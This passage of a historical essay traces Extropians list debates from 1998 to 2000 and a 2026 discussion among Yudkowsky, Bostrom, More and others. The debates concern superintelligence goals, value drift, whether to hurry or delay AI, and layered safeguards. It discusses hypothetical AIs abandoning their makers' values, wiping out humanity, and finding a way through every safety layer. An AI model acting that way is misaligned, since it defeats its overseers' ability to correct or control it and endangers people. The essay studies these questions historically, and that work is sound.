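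That clause would help the people in Yudkowsky's example if they could still vote. But it also relies on the word "human", so a machine that misunderstood who was human might be wrong about who had a vote. Bostrom offered it as a first idea and told Yudkowsky he could probably think of better ones if he tried.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagreed most about whether people were entitled to protect themselves. Bostrom wanted to make sure that superintelligences would be kind to humans and let them upload. Yudkowsky replied that making sure of this would be as immoral as torturing children to death, and more certainly immoral. Bostrom said they would have to agree to disagree, and that he would not vote for a policy of engineering "our own martyrdom". He then made a better argument, based on Yudkowsky's own uncertainty. The universe has resources to spare, he argued, and keeping some unimproved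 humans around would use few of them. If human life turned out to have great moral value, destroying it would be hundreds of times worse than what Hitler did, so even someone with no special loyalty to humanity should want to keep some humans as insurance.

Yudkowsky accepted the point only for AIs less intelligent than humans. On 28 February he wrote that he did not intend to let badly programmed AIs of that kind wipe out humanity, because humans might have intrinsic value. Bostrom asked whether he felt the same about AIs more intelligent than humans. Yudkowsky did not, and was "content to let transhumans make their own judgements". He said he would oppose any attempt to exterminate people, but that a mind intelligent enough to be sure it wasn't making a horrible mistake should be able to succeed in spite of him.

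### Does an AI need goals?

The argument resumed in February 1999 over proposed additions to an FAQ, which suggested giving posthuman minds a moral code. Billy Brown, another member, called this mind control. On 23 February he compared it to religious parents fitting a child with implants so that the child could never doubt their faith. Bostrom thought it was closer to responsible parents teaching their children good values.

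Bostrom also denied that he wanted to force anything on the machine. On 24 February he wrote that it could be free to think about morality and even to change its fundamental values, because if it really held them it would not want to change them. As long as its makers included respect for human rights among those values, "we need have nothing to fear". He thought the market might help, since nobody would want to buy nasty robots. When Brown suggested giving AIs a thorough understanding of human moral codes, and respect for them, Bostrom replied: "Understanding is not enough; the will must also be there."

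On 25 February Yudkowsky proposed setting aside objective morality, because he thought his claims held whether or not it existed. He said he could write an AI that worked without any initial goals. Its choices would follow from its knowledge and reasoning, and would change as it became more intelligent. He thought superintelligences probably had no goal systems at all, and that goal systems were peculiar to human minds.

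In *Comparative AI disasters*, Yudkowsky (1999) imagined two AIs that differ in only one way. Bostrom's has a built-in goal of maximising joy, while Yudkowsky's has only reasons for thinking that joy is probably good. At first they make the same choices. Then each redesigns its goal system. Bostrom's AI finds a goal with no reasons attached and drops it, perhaps because it takes the goal for an accident of the old design. Yudkowsky's AI can rebuild its aims from reasons spread throughout its knowledge. Yudkowsky had realised only that day that an AI could do without a goal system, and he admitted that he had been "flat wrong" to think it would keep one well into superintelligence.

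Yudkowsky had imagined both AIs, so the comparison isn't evidence that his would do better. It does show a real difficulty for Bostrom, whose plan works only if the values survive the redesign. But Yudkowsky's AI also got its starting point from its programmer, who had supplied the link between joy and goodness as a guess that the AI could later revise.

Bostrom answered on 27 February that intelligent behaviour means purposeful action, which implies a purpose. An AI could lack emotions, like a cold but shrewd military commander who wants only to defeat the enemy, but it would still need some outcome it was trying to achieve.

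Yudkowsky also doubted that a mind would keep its fundamental values, since people switch theirs whenever they change religion. His own had changed from "eat and sleep and survive" to "serve humanity", then to "bring about a Singularity", and finally to "do what is right". Bostrom thought the last of these was close to empty, because it sounded like "do what is the best thing to do". He agreed that fundamental values can change, as they may at puberty, but said people don't rationally choose such changes, except perhaps in one special scenario. He added that the values people profess are often not the ones that drive them, since otherwise more people would accept torture and death for their ideals.

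Yudkowsky asked, "So fundamental values are... whatever values don't change?" Bostrom replied on 3 March, "Not exactly," and described a simple robot called RatioBot. It has a long list of possible states of its world, each with a number for its value. It simulates every sequence of ten moves and carries out the one that leads to the best state. A slightly smarter version, RatioBotII, has an extra module that looks further ahead and sets subgoals. It can revise the subgoals whenever it finds a better route, but it judges them by the list, which holds its fundamental values.

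Yudkowsky objected that human purposes are more like beliefs, which people give up when the reasons for them fail. He asked what Bostrom would do if a Power appeared and announced that all Powers shared Bostrom's values except that "blissful" wasn't on their list. Bostrom agreed that humans don't work like RatioBot, and answered on 4 March that he might conclude he had misdescribed what he wanted. He also said he didn't understand what it would mean for values to be true.

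Bostrom had the stronger argument on the narrow question. An AI that always picks the "most correct" option needs some way of ranking options, and that ranking serves the same function as RatioBot's list even if no part of the program is labelled "goal". But this makes his claim almost true by definition, and so less useful for safety. If an AI later abandoned its respect for human rights, he could say that this had never been one of its fundamental values, but its makers would want to know that beforehand. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a later paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, assumes that the AI has goals and concedes that it is "very tricky" to determine whether something counts as an agent with goals.

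### Cows, McDonald's and drifting values

Brown was more interested in whether anyone could predict what an AI would do with a goal than in what a goal is. On 25 February he gave the example of an AI that starts with "harming humans is wrong". It might extend this to all sentient life, then to all living things, and conclude that killing a cow is as bad as killing a person. If it also believes it may use force to prevent murder, it might blow up McDonald's to save the cows. Brown didn't think this particular case was likely, but he saw no reliable way to predict what moral conclusions a complex mind would draw from its principles. He thought a mind smarter than its makers would draw conclusions they had never imagined. It might also amend the principles, or improve the mechanism that interprets them, until nothing of the original was left.

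Bostrom answered that, paradoxically, the problem should get easier again with a superintelligence, because people could state its values in a human language. He said it would avoid blowing up McDonald's if they explicitly gave it "the desire to interpret all its values the way its human creators intended them". When Brown worried that it would improve its own goal system, Bostrom asked, "Improve according to what standard?"

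An agent that judges possible changes to itself by its present values will usually reject a change that would make it act against them. Brown replied the next day that an AI would judge such changes by the same criteria people use. Anyone who thinks hard about their values, Brown argued, finds conflicts and gaps in them, and new situations force adjustments. Major changes might take human-level AIs thousands of years, but posthuman ones would think hundreds or thousands of times faster. If they ended up with a morality we disliked, Brown wrote, our own values would have led them there, and "isn't that as much as we have any right to expect?" Bostrom answered that if AIs evolved selfish values and annihilated humanity, then "emphatically NO, we have a right to expect more".

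His appeal to the makers' intentions answers the cow example, but his own distinction between recognising and wanting raises a problem for it. A superintelligence would probably understand what its makers had meant, but it would act accordingly only if it already wanted to. They would have to give it that desire while it was still too limited to understand a plain instruction. Bostrom proposed confining human-level AIs or having a group of people watch them closely. Yudkowsky objected that the goals would still have to last into the superhuman stage, and that nobody could follow what a self-designed AI was doing before then.

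Brown suspected that the more flexibly a mind could think, the less its makers could rely on the values they had planted in it, because it would soon ask why killing is wrong and its makers would have opinions but no proof. If he was right, reliable values would be hardest to preserve in the minds that most needed them. But he based this mostly on what people are like, and Bostrom's main argument was that a machine's motives need not resemble ours.

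### What Bostrom kept and what he changed

Thirteen years later, in *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended the orthogonality thesis. If it is true, one could build a superintelligence that wanted only to count grains of sand or calculate the digits of pi. He had told Yudkowsky something close to this in December 1998. He now connected the idea with David Hume's theory that beliefs cannot motivate anyone to act without some desire.

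The 2012 argument is more careful, because it doesn't depend on Hume being right. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction and planning. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them must act on them, much as Yudkowsky had hoped, an agent might be extremely intelligent in this sense and lack whatever faculty is needed to understand those facts. Bostrom also allowed for minds so alien that they have nothing like human beliefs or desires. His argument can therefore cover Yudkowsky's superintelligences without goal systems, provided that someone could build them to pursue any given end.

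In 1999 Bostrom had said that a being doesn't want to change its fundamental values "per definition". In 2012 he argued that an agent has a reason to keep its present goals, because it is then more likely to achieve them. He also listed exceptions. For example, an agent might change its goals to win others' trust, or because it had a goal about what its goals should be.

The paper cites later work by Yudkowsky and a 1997 article by Alexander Chislenko, but none of the list posts. Bostrom defended a similar view on the list and in the paper, but that doesn't establish that the exchange with Yudkowsky led to the thesis.

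He changed his mind more about how hard it would be to give a machine the right values. In December 1998, when Yudkowsky pressed him on how to control a superintelligence, he called it an interesting topic and hoped to write a paper about it over Christmas. In March 1999 he felt that with enough care people could probably avoid mistakes that would lead AIs to exterminate them. By 2012 he was warning that the orthogonality thesis did not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence goals that respected humans, and that it would probably be easier to build one whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he still held that people could in principle build one that would protect human values, but that controlling it looked quite difficult.

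## Was it safer to hurry or to wait, and what did they later conclude?

In 1999 Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence was about as likely to wipe out humanity as to help it, and he wanted to build one as fast as possible. In late March, in the thread "Yudkowsky's AI (again)", Fabulich asked why anyone should support an AI that might break them down for parts. Yudkowsky answered that if people waited, they would probably destroy themselves some other way first.

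### The odds in March 1999

He expected nanotechnology to do it. On 25 March a member who posted as den Otter quoted his estimate that humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". Yudkowsky also gave dates:

| Event | Earliest | Most realistic |
|---|---|---|
| War with nanotechnology | 2003 | before 2015 |
| A seed AI becomes superintelligent | 2006 | 2020 |
| A human becomes a Power | 2025 | 2040 |

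By his most realistic estimates, the war would come before AI, so AI had to arrive ahead of schedule. He thought turning a person into a Power would come hopelessly late, because it would take far better nanotechnology than one person would need to destroy the world.

Later that day Yudkowsky told Mike Lorrey that how the Powers would treat humans was "a fifty-fifty coinflip". Even after allowing for everything that had to happen first, he thought good treatment by the Powers was about ten times as likely as all the other happy outcomes combined.

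Yudkowsky didn't combine these figures, but they imply a limit on how likely he thought AI was to arrive in time. If nearly all good outcomes depend on superintelligent AI, the chance of a good outcome is about the chance of reaching such AI before ruin multiplied by the chance that it then treats people well. With the chance of good treatment at 50% and the chance of a good outcome at no more than 30%, the chance of reaching AI in time can't be more than about 60%. This inference assumes that "making it" meant coming through the Singularity safely. He may have meant only reaching it, since he had just been writing about humanity wiping itself out beforehand. In that case, the chance of reaching it was at most 30% and the chance of a good outcome at most 15%.

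If people delay AI to make it safer, N falls because there is more time for a war, but g may rise. If N starts at 60% and g at 50%, the delay helps only if N × g rises above 30%.

| Chance of reaching AI after the delay | Chance of good treatment needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 55% | 55% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 40% | 75% |
| 30% | 100% |

So a delay that lowered N by ten points would be worthwhile if it raised the odds of good treatment from 50% to anything above 60%. The case for hurrying depends on g staying roughly the same, and Yudkowsky thought it would. On 28 July he told den Otter that the probability of a friendly superintelligence was "absolute", meaning that nobody could increase it. In a post of 21 October he wrote that if benevolent Powers were possible, it would be because nothing interfered with their creation, and not because people had "mounted a heroic effort". If he was right,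 waiting could only make things worse. But he was guessing about minds that nobody had built, and Bostrom, who argued for precautions and built-in values, assumed that people could improve the odds.

### Den Otter's case for delay

Den Otter thought Powers were a greater danger than the nanotechnology Yudkowsky feared, and compared the two to "God vs monkeys with fancy toys". He argued that people might survive a nanowar by moving to Mars and working on uploading there, but would be entirely at the mercy of a Power, whether it had started out as a program or as another human being. He concluded that any Power other than oneself was an unacceptable threat, and that a rational person would delay the Singularity "at (almost?) any cost until he can transcend himself". Lyle Burkhead told them they had no idea how bizarre their discussion of nanowar and Mars colonies looked to an outsider.

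Den Otter's reasoning was openly selfish, but part of it should worry altruists too. He wrote on 24 July that nanotechnology "leaves some room for error", whereas a hostile superintelligence leaves little or none. If some people survived a war, they could try again. Yudkowsky replied that he saw little difference between vaporizing the Earth and "just toasting it to charcoal", which is fair only if the war would kill everyone.

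Yudkowsky's answer to the selfish part of den Otter's argument was stronger. He wrote on 25 March that if only one person could ever become a Power, everyone who accepted the argument would have to sabotage everyone else, a situation he called "a snake-pit". He put den Otter's chance of winning at no more than one in a hundred, and said the delay would meanwhile make a war more likely. He concluded that even someone who cared only about himself would do better to back an AI that might be kind to everybody.

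When Lorrey asked Den Otter whom he trusted, Den Otter replied "No-one of course" and proposed that a small group pool its money and upload at the same moment. Lorrey suggested screening the candidates with lie detectors and something like an oath of office. Den Otter thought this would catch only the bad liars, and pointed out that even the most altruistic person might turn into a genocidal Power. That was also a problem for his own plan, because each member would be betting on what the others became. In January 2000 Yudkowsky argued that if becoming a Power might destroy someone's concern for other people, it might equally destroy their concern for themselves, and then being first would be worth nothing.

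Billy Brown also wanted to hurry, but he thought people would probably survive advanced technology even without an early AI. None of the scary stories about the Singularity made sense to him. His main objection to waiting was that more people would die before anyone achieved practical immortality.

### Could anyone have slowed it down?

The argument resumed in July 1999. Yudkowsky now predicted nanotechnology in 2015, AI in 2020, the first uploading in 2040 and uploading for the average person in 2060. He said that for everyone to upload together, den Otter would have to prevent a nanowar for 45 years and keep Yudkowsky from writing an AI for 40. Den Otter replied that he needed only the first wave of uploads, which reduced these figures to 25 and 20 years. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky's own dates left five years between nanotechnology and AI, ample time for nanotechnology to wipe out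 civilization if it was as dangerous as Yudkowsky believed.

Later in the exchange Yudkowsky gave an "extremely pessimistic" 10% chance that AIs would be benevolent, and an "extremely optimistic" 1% chance that den Otter would be among the first six people to upload. He concluded that working on AI was ten times better. Den Otter asked whether he would get into a machine that killed him 90% of the time. Yudkowsky answered on 28 July that den Otter hadn't offered him better odds. But his comparison was between the chance of an outcome that affects everybody and the chance that one man would be among the first to upload. Den Otter had also said that the first group to upload could just as well have 600 or 6,000 members.

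On 28 July, More wrote that he couldn't see why superintelligences would treat uploaded humans as competitors, since rich countries gain when poor ones develop. He thought that even very powerful minds should benefit from exchange, but he agreed that some might want to wipe us out and that people should face this from "a position of strength". He preferred augmenting humans to building independent AIs, writing "I want to *become* something better", though he wasn't sure how much anyone could influence the pace of either kind of research. Members also disputed that year whether people could safely confine a superintelligence.

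Den Otter thought the deciding factor was how likely a devastating war was in the next thirty years or so. The world had gone more than fifty years without a nuclear war, which he called a pretty good precedent. Yudkowsky replied on 1 August that nuclear arsenals are slow to build, easy to see coming and don't copy themselves, whereas with nanotechnology one person in a laboratory might have a complete arsenal within hours. That is a good reason not to rely on the precedent, but his case for hurrying also depended on when the technology would arrive, which this argument doesn't establish. 2015 passed without a nanotechnology war, and nobody has yet built the machines he feared.

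### The Sysop

By January 2000 den Otter was willing to assume a 50% chance that AIs would cause our extinction. "That's good enough for me!" Yudkowsky replied. On 12 March, in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) made den Otter a more attractive offer. If nothing forced all advanced minds towards the same ultimate goal, he wrote, it should be possible to build a "Sysop Mind" that carried out a set of instructions "for lack of anything better to do". It would let everyone upload and upgrade, and stop them from harming one another. He thought someone could realistically build a seed AI with these instructions before 2015.

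Den Otter called superhuman AI "Russian roulette", suitable only for people with nothing left to lose, and asked, "Who monitors the Sysop?" He said the list would be outraged if a government proposed chip implants that stopped people from hurting each other. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had always said only a superintelligence could discover what was right, yet the Sysop's rule against harm assumed that Yudkowsky already knew. The objection was fair, since Yudkowsky had told Bostrom not to build human values into a machine. Yudkowsky could answer that the instructions would matter only if there was nothing to discover, but this was still a large concession, because he now thought that in that case, at least, the programmers' choice of instructions could affect how people fared.

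The next day Yudkowsky listed what they agreed on. AI motivations were a coin flip, and nobody could coerce a sufficiently advanced mind, even by writing its source code. They still disagreed about whether uploading offered a selfish person better odds. Yudkowsky put the chance that a Sysop would work at 30% or more, and the chance that uploading without one would work for any given person at 0.1% or less. Neither man could measure these odds, so the 300-fold difference mainly shows how confident Yudkowsky was.

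### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set out how to hurry. He wanted a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. Volunteers would write the core software in the open, and a new AI industry would share the rest of the work. He wanted supporters to oppose attempts to regulate AI and, if that failed, to evade the rules, moving the project to Australia or China if necessary. The plan also called for a non-profit to fund the work, and in July 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute. The institute soon dropped the open-source approach in favour of a private team.

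*Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the Institute's web page from that October. The Institute's best guess was that its AI would pass human level "probably around 2008 or 2010". It also said that, with this design, such minds would be friendly to humanity.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) then treated benevolence as something designers have to produce. He analysed how an AI's psychology would probably differ from a human's, and which differences depended on design decisions. In the terms used above, he now believed that people could raise g. That should have made him reconsider the case for hurrying, but it didn't. By his own later account, he first justified the work as a contingency plan in case life turned out to be meaningless, and he still meant to start programming as soon as the Institute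 had the money.

Bostrom also wanted superintelligence early. In a 2002 passage quoted in the satirical post, he wrote that superintelligence had dangers we would have to face at some point anyway, and that getting it early would reduce other dangers. He argued that it would shorten the period between dangerous nanotechnology and adequate defences, whereas getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. His argument is much the same as Yudkowsky's, except that it gives no dates.

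Yudkowsky dated his real change of mind to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, published on 30 September 2008, he described looking back at his 1997 proposals and realising that, so far as they were coherent, they would have killed everyone. He had argued carefully for going "forward at full speed" and had claimed to allow for the risk of a fundamental mistake, but the possibility had never seemed real to him. He decided that he should have refused to proceed until he knew it was safe. He also wrote that he "was not being graded on a curve". This applies to his replies to den Otter, which mostly showed that AI had better odds than uploading, because AI could have been the best option available and still have been fatal.

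Readers of the essay again debated whether to hurry or wait. One objected that making AI safe would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so someone else would probably build it before anyone who put safety first. Another answered that building it faster was pointless without knowing that the plan led to a good outcome.

On 29 December 2004 Yudkowsky had given a different account of his error, saying he had been wrong about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" (superintelligences). He thought he would have made the mistake even if nobody on the Extropians list had argued with him. As he now saw it, relatives and others had kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He thought the two were connected in humans, and he had defended that view so hard that he wrongly extended it to AIs.

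"Inevitable" describes his views of 1996 better than those of 1999. In August 1999 he told den Otter that he used to think the Powers would "be nice to us" but no longer knew. By the March thread he had lost that certainty, but he had not yet dropped the belief that careful design couldn't improve the odds. In 2004 he still thought time was short, but the race was now to build a friendly AI before someone else built a self-improving one without solving the problem of friendliness. He thought the friendly one was harder to build.

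### The debate of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Yudkowsky, More and Sandberg argued about AI again, online, with Natasha Vita-More, a futurist who had also been active on the list. Vita-More (2025) had invited people in *AI and Human Change* to an unscripted conversation among "four longtime friends".

In 1999 Yudkowsky had planned to evade rules much milder than the global halt he now wanted. According to *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), Stellar Moments' summary of the recording, he said that any superintelligence built by methods its makers can't see into would kill everyone. He proposed that the United States and China agree to ban anyone from building one, and that they bomb the data centres of any country that broke the ban.

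He had also changed his mind about whether to start from humans or machines. In July 1999 he told den Otter that he would rather trust an AI than an upload, or even than himself. In 2026 he had "some hope" for making humans more intelligent, because many humans start out friendly and one can check whether they have stayed that way. He imagined a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads altering one of their number and watching what happened. This resembles den Otter's group, except that the uploads' purpose is to keep everyone safe. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), an account by a declared supporter of AI, describes him as sceptical of augmentation, but he was speaking partly about merging with AI, which is a different proposal.

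Yudkowsky told the others that he shared their values but disagreed with their predictions. He could not truthfully have said that in July 1999, when he announced that his first allegiance was not to humanity.

Max More changed his view less. He still accepted that AI carries risks, but he now put more weight on the harm of going without it. He argued that everyone alive is dying of ageing and that AI might prevent this, so blocking it would also lead to deaths. Billy Brown had made the same argument in 1999. Its strength depends on the size of the risk. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Even if a superintelligence would end all of those deaths at once, less than 1% of the people now alive would die because of a year's delay. The delay would be worth it for them if it cut the chance of killing everyone by one percentage point. But More also doubted that anyone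 could stop AI without a global authoritarian regime, which he considered an existential threat in itself, and a ban might last far longer than a year. He also saw no reason why many AIs with different training should all turn against people.

Vita-More wanted people to merge with AI and to give some weight to the preferences machines express. She called this "bilateral alignment" and argued that every relationship needs some slack. The Human+ AI Project, which convened the event, objects on its website that Yudkowsky's examples assume rigid goals and leave out the feedback and oversight that shape real systems. Yudkowsky replied in the debate that a machine with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to you, will treat you much as a machine with one such goal would.

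Sandberg thought the risks were real but that approximate safety might be enough. He defended what safety engineers call the Swiss cheese model, in which every safeguard has holes but several layers together stop most failures. If three safeguards each miss one failure in ten, and their misses are independent, only one failure in a thousand gets through all three. But a mind looking for the holes may find a way through every layer, and then this calculation no longer holds. Sandberg conceded that the layers would eventually fail, and said the practical question was whether people could build enough of them. That fits his doubt in 1998 that any small group could outpace the rest of the world. If he was right about that, people would have time to repair a layer after it failed, though they might not in the fast takeoff that Yudkowsky expected.
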